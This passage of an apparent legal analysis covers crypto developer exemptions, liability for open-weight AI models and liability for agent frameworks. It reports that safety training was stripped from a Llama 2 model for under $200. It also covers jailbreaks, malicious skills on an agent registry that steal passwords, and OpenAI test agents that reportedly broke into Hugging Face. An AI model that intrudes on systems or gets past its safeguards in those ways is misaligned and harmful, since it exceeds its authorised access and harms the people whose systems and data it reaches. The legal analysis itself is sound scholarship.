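The BRCA's best chance of becoming law was as part of a much larger bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, which would divide cryptocurrency regulation between federal agencies. The House passed its version in July 2025. The Senate Banking Committee approved another by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, according to *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*, from Senator Lummis's office. In July 2026, Republican leaders combined that version with a bill from the Agriculture Committee.

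The larger bill protected developers who lacked control but placed duties on protocols that somebody controlled. A trading protocol would generally not count as decentralized if one person, or several people acting together, could control it or materially change how it worked. In September, The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) reported that the revised text would require these "non-decentralized" protocols to register with the CFTC and would direct the CFTC and the Treasury to write rules for them.

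This would partly answer Commissioner Mersinger's complaint that protocols had no suitable way to register. It also resembles the distinction in *Van Loon* between immutable contracts and contracts that someone can change. A company that kept the keys to an exchange could not avoid regulation by arguing that its software ran automatically.

DAOs are harder to classify because power may be spread across thousands of token holders. The July text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* would favor them by not treating a "decentralized governance system" as a single person or as a group acting under common control. Members would count as separate people unless they shared a controller or had an understanding to exercise control jointly.

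Judge Orrick had taken nearly the opposite view when he treated Ooki DAO as a single association. Under the July text, regulators would have had to show that particular members coordinated their power. That is fair to a small holder who never votes, but it could also help a few large holders who informally vote the same way, because regulators might find it hard to prove that they had an understanding.

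Most people reach protocols through websites, so websites needed separate treatment. An earlier Agriculture Committee bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) defined a "decentralized finance messaging system" as an application that lets a user send instructions to a decentralized trading protocol. An application would not qualify if it let anyone but the user control the user's funds or execute the user's transactions.

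A simple website that passes instructions from a wallet to an exchange would fit this definition. Tornado Cash was not a trading protocol, but its relayers show how the wording could cause disputes. A prosecutor would probably argue that the relayer executed the withdrawal, while a developer would probably argue that the user had already authorized it and the contract executed it.

The July text also had a section on the illicit-finance duties of messaging systems, so its drafters did not intend to exempt websites entirely. For mixers, it proposed a study.

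### The case for and against the exemption

Supporters of the BRCA argue that developers need to know the rules before they risk prison. The Block reports that much of the industry backs the bill because it would give developers legal certainty and discourage them from moving abroad. The industry has some reason to complain, since prosecutors read the criminal statute more broadly than FinCEN's 2019 guidance had suggested. Wyden, a Democrat, and Lummis, a Republican, told the attorney general in 2024 that this reading made it hard for ordinary Americans to work out their legal duties.

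A registered money transmitter has to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, which the developer of an immutable contract may be unable to do. Requiring such a developer to register would in practice ban the software. This is a better argument for legal protection than the threat of losing developers to other countries, which by itself does not show that the rules are wrong and could be raised against almost any regulation.

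Some law enforcement groups see that as a reason not to exempt it. In its *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (August 2026), the National Sheriffs' Association objected to what it called a "blanket exemption" for decentralized finance, including non-controlling developers. It complained that the bill's drafters would free these platforms from money-laundering rules even though they knew criminals would use them. The Block reports that other law enforcement groups and some Catholic leaders have warned that the BRCA could hinder investigations and weaken safeguards against human trafficking.

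In January 2026 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Dick Durbin, its senior Democrat, objected that the BRCA would weaken the law against unlicensed money transmitting. They added that their committee, which is responsible for criminal law, had not had a proper chance to review the proposal.

Under the January wording, Samourai's founders might have escaped the only charge to which they pleaded guilty, and prosecutors would have had to prove the laundering conspiracy instead. Whether that is a loophole or a proper safeguard depends on whether someone who knows about criminal users, but has not agreed to help them, should go to prison.

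"Blanket exemption" is an exaggeration, because the BRCA would still leave custodial businesses and conspirators exposed to liability. The sheriffs have a stronger argument about websites. The BRCA's protection depends on whether a developer controls users' money, but a developer without that control may still be able to block a thief's address from a site. Congress could require reasonable screening on websites without treating the developer as a bank or requiring impossible changes to an immutable contract.

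### The failed vote and what remains of the bill

Senate Republicans released a 635-page "final" offer on 13 September. *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (Ng, 2026) reports that it changed the BRCA and the rules on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a steady price. The major changes, though, concerned government officials' involvement with digital assets, and Republicans hoped they would win over Democrats.

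On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the CLARITY Act, as reported in EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. Because the vote was procedural, senators never voted on the bill itself. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributes the defeat to Democrats and a handful of Republicans.

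It is hard to infer from the vote how many senators opposed protecting developers, because the bill covered so much else. Some might have supported the BRCA but disliked the ethics rules, while others might have accepted the BRCA in order to get exchanges regulated.

The CLARITY Act, the separate BRCA and the bill to narrow Section 1960 will all expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) judged in mid-November that the CLARITY Act was unlikely to pass in time. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and some House Democrats are discussing a broader bill that would build on Representative Maxine Waters's proposals to protect cryptocurrency investors. It is unclear whether that bill would include anything like the BRCA.

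### How the EU draws the line

The EU already has a general law for cryptocurrency businesses, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) of 2023. Since December 2024, it has required companies to get authorization before they hold, exchange or transfer cryptocurrency for customers, with a transition period for existing firms. According to its preamble, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" fall outside the regulation.

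This resembles the American bills but gives developers less precise guidance. MiCA does not define "fully decentralised", and under its preamble the rules can apply when only part of a service is decentralized. There is a strong argument that the immutable Tornado Cash pools fall outside MiCA. The argument is weaker for the relayers, because MiCA regulates services that transfer cryptocurrency from one address to another on someone's behalf.

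The EU is stricter than the United States about anonymizing services. A 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, bars banks and cryptocurrency companies from offering anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers hide their transactions. A custodial mixer can register with FinCEN in the United States, but a regulated company in the EU could hardly offer one.

The regulation's preamble excludes providers of hardware, software and self-hosted wallets if they have no access to or control over users' wallets. The ban would therefore apply to a company that mixed customers' coins itself, but not to a developer who publishes a privacy tool. MiCA separately restricts trading platforms from listing coins with built-in anonymity, which could make those coins harder to buy even though people may still publish the software behind them.

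Neither regulation replaces national criminal law. A 2018 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional money laundering, and also lets them punish people who suspected, or should have known, that property came from crime. A developer might therefore need no licence anywhere in the EU and still face a laundering charge in the Netherlands, as Alexey Pertsev did.

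## Who is liable for harm done with an open-weight AI model?

Someone who uses an AI model to hurt people is liable for the harm, no matter who trained the model. A developer who published the weights may be liable too. In the United States in late 2026, the most likely basis is negligence, a civil claim for carelessness. The victim would have to prove that a careful developer would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the harm. Both are hard to prove when anyone can download and alter the model. Under a new EU law on defective products, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but the law exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially.

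### Who does what

Suppose a company trains a model and posts the weights online. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on new examples) so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then posts the altered copy. A start-up runs that copy on its own servers as a paid chatbot. A thief uses the chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

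| Role | What they control |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | Training, safety testing, and whether and how to release the model |
| Fine-tuner | The changes to the model, and whether to share the altered copy |
| Repository that stores the files | Whether people can still download them, but not copies they already have |
| Host that runs the model for others | Who can use it, what the host monitors, and when to shut it down |
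| User | What to ask for and what to do with the answer |

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight models, argues that each of these people should answer for the choices they controlled. It criticises the public debate for often treating the developer's decision to release as the only one that counts. Dividing blame by control is sensible, but a developer's lack of control after release is no defence to negligence if giving up control was the careless act, as when someone leaves a loaded gun in a playground.

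Openness is also a matter of degree, because a developer can share some parts of an AI system and keep others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) list parts such as computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). If the developer publishes the weights but not the training data, for example, the start-up may have no good way to find out what dangerous material the model learned from.

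### Duty and breach

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers negligence the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Software has no general exemption. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from claims over what their users post, does not cover software as such.

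People ordinarily owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Courts make exceptions for some everyday businesses whose customers may do harm. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that buyers have a driving licence. But Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it.

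A general-purpose model is more like a car, because most people use it lawfully. A model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen would be closer to anthrax. Some people in the industry want makers of general models to have no duty. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability. Ramakrishnan calls the no-liability position "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty so that developers don't withhold useful models.

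The duty already has one large gap, because American negligence law only narrowly covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a fraudster uses a model to trick a pensioner into handing over her savings, she may have no negligence claim against the developer, however carelessly it released the model. The dead patient's family in the hospital example would not face this limit, because a death is physical harm.

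A developer breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that courts could judge a developer's care against emerging industry standards, such as hiring people to attack the model before release, analysing its risks and paying for outside audits. Following these standards would help a developer's defence but not guarantee its success, because a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

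### What a safeguard is worth

One common test of breach compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless to skip a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is its burden, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability.

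Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. Since that is more than the safeguard costs, a developer who leaves it out has probably been careless.

Now suppose the developer releases the weights and some wrongdoers can strip out the safeguard. If those wrongdoers account for a share *s* of the risk that the safeguard would otherwise have removed, the safeguard's value falls to $5 million × (1 − *s*).

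| Share of that risk from people who can strip the safeguard | Chance of disaster with the safeguard | What the safeguard is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | $5 million |
| 60% | 1.6% | $2 million |
| 80% | 1.8% | $1 million |
| 95% | 1.95% | $250,000 |

Above 60%, the safeguard costs more than it is worth, so under this test a developer could reasonably leave it out. High figures are realistic, since in 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the people most determined to cause a disaster are also the most likely to remove safeguards. Ramakrishnan reports that researchers have not yet succeeded in building safeguards that resist removal.

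It would be strange if a developer could escape liability by making its own safeguards useless. The victim can instead challenge the decision to publish the weights. If the developer had kept them private and offered the model through a website, nobody could have removed the safeguard directly, and it would have provided its full $5 million benefit at a cost of $2 million. On these figures, publishing is reasonable only if it brings at least $3 million in benefits that the website would not, such as letting independent researchers study the model or hospitals run it without sending patients' records to another company.

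The developer's best reply may be that withholding the weights would have changed little. If an equally capable model was already free to download, keeping this one private might have cut the chance of disaster only from 2% to 1.9%, reducing expected harm by $500,000. This is a fair argument about one release, but it is weaker if several developers release similar models at about the same time and each cites the others' releases in its defense.

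Real developers cannot estimate these chances so precisely, and jurors are more likely to ask what a careful company would have done than to multiply percentages. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also warns against letting developers claim that they can predict a model's benefits but not its harms.

### Causation and other people's crimes

The victim also has to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have found the problem and that the developer would then have changed its plans. If the thief would have written the same malicious software with another model, the claim probably fails.

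With open weights, it may be impossible to tell which model a thief used. A hosted service usually keeps records of what its users asked, but a developer gets no record of what people do with a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release open weights, the riskier option. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a developer who releases open weights without a good reason is more likely to be found in breach of its duty of care.

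Courts sometimes require less proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, jurors may infer that the negligence caused it. This would help a family who could show which model the thief had used, but it would help less if he could have used any of five models from five developers.

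The developer may also argue that the thief's crime broke the chain of causation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has long rejected that argument where the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. A developer who released a model despite a known risk that thieves would use it against hospitals could not easily claim that the theft was unexpected.

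*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a version of this defence in which the user has "jailbroken" the model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The paper would allow the defence only for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise developers could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. By that standard, a developer would have a weak defence if a user got past the safeguards with a $200 fine-tuning run.

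Innocent mistakes by others are different. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives its weights to a university building a tool for diagnosing rare diseases. If the university fine-tunes the model carelessly and the tool misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The hobbyist in the hospital example is in a worse position than either because the hobbyist deliberately removed a safeguard. But hobbyists can be hard to identify and may have no money, so a victim's lawyer will seek compensation from the developer.

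### Is a model a product?

Product liability can be easier on victims because some forms do not require proof of carelessness. Victims need to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured them. But for design defects, American courts often ask whether a safer alternative was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is close to the negligence test.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that the Lyft app was a product. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a New York trial court let product liability claims over an algorithm's design go ahead in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a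 case against TikTok's owner.

Even if a model is a product, product liability covers only people who sell or distribute products commercially. That arguably includes a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, but almost certainly not a university that releases them for research. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should hesitate to extend the rules to non-commercial releases, because product liability usually applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If the rules were extended, a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective model could be liable for a flaw the developer had created.

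Design defect also fits AI models awkwardly. A developer writes the system prompt but doesn't write the weights, which are set by training. If the complaint is that the developer did not test the model enough, negligence describes it better than a design-defect claim, which would require jurors to imagine an alternative set of several billion weights.

### What the chatbot suits are about

The first major ruling on harm from a chatbot concerned a hosted service. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas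 expressed in the conversations.

She also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a defective component, partly because the complaint alleged that Google was closely involved in building the model into the app. Such involvement would be hard to allege against a developer who posts weights online and has no contact with the companies that use them. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four others, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

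Other families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that the company's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, but ChatGPT kept talking to him. OpenAI has answered that he was already mentally ill. Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her.

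If a teenager is harmed while using a chatbot hosted by a company, his parents can challenge what the company did at any point in the conversation, because it could have changed the model, ended the chat or suspended his account. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer can do none of these things. His parents can then challenge only what the developer did before release and perhaps a lack of warnings, unless the developer later learned of a danger and said nothing.

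### Suits against companies that release weights

The best-known suits against developers of open-weight models concern copyright. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. The artists argued that the model was built largely on copyrighted works and could reproduce them. In August 2024, the court let them pursue a claim that Stability AI had induced infringement by distributing it. The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision will probably make that claim harder to win, because Stable Diffusion also has many lawful uses.

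In November 2025, an English judge ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used in training, because the weights did not store those pictures. Getty then got permission to appeal. The ruling is of little help in deciding who is liable for injuries, since Getty's complaint is about copying rather than about what a criminal did with the model.

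A closer case is a suit from 12 November 2026, described in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The nonprofits want a California court to halt advanced AI development, citing inadequate safeguards and autonomous misconduct by AI systems. Meta and Google have both released open-weight models, but the suit challenges frontier development in general and does not depend on how a company releases its models. The prominent injury cases involve hosted services or AI systems that a company was running itself, though there may be a lesser-known one over downloaded weights.

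### What a licence can disclaim

Most open licences offer the software "as is" and disclaim liability for any damage. This disclaimer can protect a developer if a start-up downloads the model and loses money because it is unreliable. But courts may refuse to enforce the disclaimer, especially against a consumer with a physical injury or where the developer was grossly negligent.

A licence's disclaimer does not bind people who never agreed to it. The hospital patient never did, so the family's negligence claim does not depend on the licence. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving something away does not create immunity either.

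Some licences also forbid harmful uses, such as building weapons. The ban gives the developer grounds to sue a user who breaks it, and it is some evidence that the developer did not want the crime to happen. But a criminal will ignore the ban, and the developer cannot take back a copy of the model. If the developer knows this, the ban is a weak substitute for a safeguard. It could even help a victim sue the developer, by showing that the developer had foreseen the misuse.

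### The EU's new product rules

American courts disagree on whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats all software as one, including AI systems, whether people download it or use it through the cloud. Under the directive, a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write them into national law by that date. Earlier releases remain under a 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

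The directive does not mention weights. Its preamble excludes "information" and the "mere source code of software", so a developer could argue that weights are information because they are a file of numbers. The argument is not very strong, because the directive covers digital files that make a machine such as a 3D printer produce an object, and weights are similarly functional.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The preamble gives the examples of misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration and by children. Foreseeable misuse probably does not include a criminal's deliberate attack on someone else. If the model is defective, however, the manufacturer stays fully liable even when a third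 party's act contributed to the damage, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw. A hospital patient's family would therefore focus on arguing that a model is defective in itself if anyone can remove its safeguards for $200.

The family would get some help with proof. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions and can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

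The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Lost money and invasions of privacy do not count on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable under the directive for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Someone whose photograph a stranger turned into a fake nude would need medical evidence of psychological harm to claim compensation.

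Developers cannot use licence terms to limit their liability to an injured person, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.

### How far the open-source exemption goes

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". Posting software on an open repository does not by itself make it commercial. A non-profit will usually qualify for this exemption, and so will a student who shares a fine-tuned model as a hobby. If a company builds the student's model into a product it sells, the company, not the student, is liable for the model's defects.

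The exemption is less certain for businesses that give weights away. The directive covers free products supplied as part of a commercial activity, and charging a price or collecting personal data for most purposes makes the supply commercial. A cloud company that publishes a model so that customers will rent its servers to run it has an obvious business reason, so it should not count on the exemption. The preamble also describes open-source software as software with openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. A developer who publishes only the weights, or bans some uses, may not meet that description.

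Liability is harder to assign when someone else has fine-tuned the model. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The original developer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after release. But a product is still within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" the modification, and an open licence expressly authorizes everyone to modify the model. Read literally, the directive could make a commercial developer liable for changes made by strangers.

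A court would probably resist that reading. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But granting permission in a licence goes further, so commercial developers have reason to worry until a court decides.

The exemption removes only the strict liability under this directive. A victim can still sue under a country's ordinary fault-based law, which varies by member state. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

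### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and lets authorities fine them, but does not itself give victims a claim for damages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

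Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the first two duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to ask for permission.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that the largest models passed some years ago. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Reducing risk after release is much harder with published weights than with a hosted service, so developers who publish them have to do most of that work beforehand.

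A fine-tuner usually takes on few of these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A $200 fine-tuning run on a large model uses far less than that, but it may make the model more dangerous than an expensive run that teaches it Finnish would.

The Act can still matter in a lawsuit. Under the product liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Victims will probably argue that the Act's systemic-risk duties are requirements of this kind.

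### American statutes and bills

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays for harm from AI. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. Like the cryptocurrency bills, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of misused advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI, by contrast, backed a bill in April that would limit liability for mass deaths or financial disasters, according to a Wired headline reproduced in Currier (2026), *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths*.

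California has gone furthest among the states. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" covers people who fine-tune a model. The section blocks only that defence, and the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an early attempt to use the section. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models. A legal nonprofit sued under California's computer crime law, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Telecompaper's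 *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models* reports that the state brought its own case in November and called the attack predictable given how OpenAI ran its tests. In both cases OpenAI had built the agents and was running them. The section would be much less useful against a developer whose weights a stranger had downloaded, because that developer would blame the stranger rather than the AI.

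California and New York have also passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Victims cannot sue under California's, but a developer's published plan could still be useful evidence of what reasonable care required, particularly if the developer did not follow it.

An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have dealt with open weights more directly. Its duty of reasonable care, quoted in Lawfare, would have applied to any "covered model or covered model derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A derivative could include a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, so the developer would have had to consider altered versions before releasing the original. Ordinary negligence law may lead to a similar duty, since developers can foresee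 that people will alter their models.

### Tools built for abuse

Some newer laws avoid the problem of neutral software by targeting tools made for a harmful purpose. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. Some of its provisions may not be in force. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create child sexual abuse material.

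The developer of a general image model should be outside both laws, even if some users abuse the model, but both cover a fine-tuner who trains it on abusive pictures and shares the result. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Cox* between a service that people misuse and one tailored to misuse. The line is easier to apply here than in the mixer cases, because a wish for financial privacy can innocently explain a mixer, while a model fine-tuned on abusive pictures has no comparable explanation.

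People trying to prevent abuse can also break such laws. A safety researcher who tests whether a model can produce illegal images might commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorized developers and child protection groups carry out such tests. Being able to test before release matters especially for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies people already have.

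A 2025 California law lets victims and public prosecutors sue those who knowingly help to create or share sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, including companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what it does. A repository or cloud host would face more legal risk under this law than the original developer, because it can still respond to a complaint. The federal Take It Down Act, also from 2025, punishes people who publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not ban the software that makes them.

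## Who is liable for what an AI agent framework is used to do?

An agent framework is software that lets an AI model act through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. When an agent causes trouble, the dispute is usually over whether the user or a company running it is responsible. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no prominent lawsuit against the developer of an open-source framework over what a user's agent did. The closest case concerns NVIDIA, which supplied customers with a framework for training AI models, along with scripts that downloaded pirated books.

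### The parts of an agent framework

OpenClaw is a popular open-source framework that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

| Part | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Chooses the next step | An AI company, over the internet, or the user, who can run an open-weight model |
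| Control loop | Passes messages between the user, the model and the tools until the task is finished | The framework's developers |
| Tools | Open web pages, run commands and edit files | Mostly the framework's developers |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent can do without asking | The user, starting from the developers' default settings |
| Add-ons, called "skills" | Supply instructions and code for particular jobs | Anyone, often through a public registry called ClawHub |
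| Accounts and passwords | Give the agent access to email, shops and so on | The user |

Suppose Maria asks her agent to order the cheapest ink for her printer. The control loop sends the model her request and a list of the tools it can use. The model replies with an instruction to open a shop's website. If Maria's permissions allow that, the framework opens the page and sends its contents back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has placed the order.

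OpenClaw's developers don't see Maria's request and can't stop it. If she uses a hosted model, the company that runs it receives all her requests and can refuse any of them or close her account, so it has much more continuing control than the developers do.

The developers have more control over add-ons. The OpenClaw project runs ClawHub and can remove a skill from it, though not from computers that already have a copy. In early 2026 security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills there, including some that stole passwords. Someone who writes a malicious skill is in much the same legal position as the author of a computer virus. The project's liability is less clear and would probably depend on what it knew about the skill and how it responded.

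### NVIDIA's download scripts

The AI chipmaker NVIDIA also supplies software for training language models, including the NeMo Megatron framework. Customers can use the framework to train a model on any text they choose. Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued NVIDIA in a proposed class action over their copyrighted books.

The authors' two main accusations were that NVIDIA had copied their books to train its own models and that it had helped its customers copy them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, the complaint described scripts, supplied through NeMo Megatron and a platform called BigNLP, that automatically downloaded The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile is a large collection of text that included a dataset of about 196,640 books.

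NVIDIA asked the court to dismiss the claims about its customers, relying on *Cox*, which limits liability for contributory infringement to suppliers who induce infringement or tailor a service to it. NVIDIA argued that the authors suing it had to show it had advertised or promoted infringing uses, and that they had not. A framework that can train a model on any text has substantial lawful uses, so it would be hard to call the framework as a whole tailored to infringement.

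In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court for the Northern District of California let the contributory infringement claim proceed on both grounds. On inducement, he held that advertising is only one way a supplier can encourage infringement. Writing and distributing code that downloads and extracts copyrighted files could be another.

To decide whether the software was tailored to infringement, the judge examined the scripts rather than the framework. The authors alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and if that is true, the framework's lawful uses do not help NVIDIA. He also found that the authors had adequately alleged knowledge. NVIDIA had used The Pile to train several of its own models before giving customers a way to download it, so it allegedly knew about this particular dataset, not just that some customers might misuse its software.

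It makes sense to look at NVIDIA's scripts separately, because otherwise a company could protect almost any infringing tool by bundling it with a large, useful program. But a court could also divide software too finely. For example, the few lines of a web browser that save an image might, in isolation, seem to do nothing except copy other people's pictures. A sensible unit is probably a component that someone chose to add for a particular job and could have left out without harming the rest. The scripts seem to fit, because customers could have trained models on other text without them.

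NVIDIA can still reasonably reply that customers may have wanted the scripts for the scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles in The Pile rather than the books. That reply would be stronger if the scripts let customers leave the books out. NVIDIA could also argue that its customers' copying was fair use, in which case there was no infringement for it to contribute to. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), another judge in the same district held that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

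Tigar's reasoning on inducement is more debatable. If distributing code can itself count as encouragement, the same scripts can satisfy both routes to liability that the Supreme Court described as separate in *Cox*. NVIDIA is still fairly far from a neutral publisher, because its scripts allegedly fetched one specific collection that the company knew contained pirated books.

Judge Tigar dismissed only the vicarious infringement claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses vicarious liability claim but allows all others*. That claim requires control over the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement. The plaintiffs had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books. They also had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers. Tigar allowed them to amend the claim.

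The ruling on vicarious liability helps developers of downloadable frameworks, who rarely have any control over their users. A company that ran the same scripts for customers on its own servers would be easier to sue for vicarious liability, because it could refuse to download the books.

Tigar had to assume at this stage that the authors' factual allegations were true, so the decision does not establish that NVIDIA did anything wrong. The authors still have to prove what the scripts did, why NVIDIA wrote them and whether customers used them to copy the books. NVIDIA already disputes some of the facts and says it trained one of the models, Megatron 345M, on other parts of The Pile. Anyone citing the May order should check the docket for an amended complaint or a later ruling.

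A bundled skill that downloads films from a pirate site would be an agent framework's equivalent of NVIDIA's scripts. *Nazemian* suggests that a court would judge the skill on its own and that the skill's author could be liable even if the rest of the framework is neutral. If a stranger wrote the skill and uploaded it to a registry, the framework's developers would have a much better defence, at least until they learned about the skill.

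### Who is the actor when an agent uses a website?

In a computer-intrusion case, a court has to decide who accessed the computer. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorized access. Victims can also sue. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a company in Amazon's position must show that the defendant obtained information through such access and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

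Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser carries out these instructions, so Amazon receives requests from the user's computer and none directly from Perplexity.

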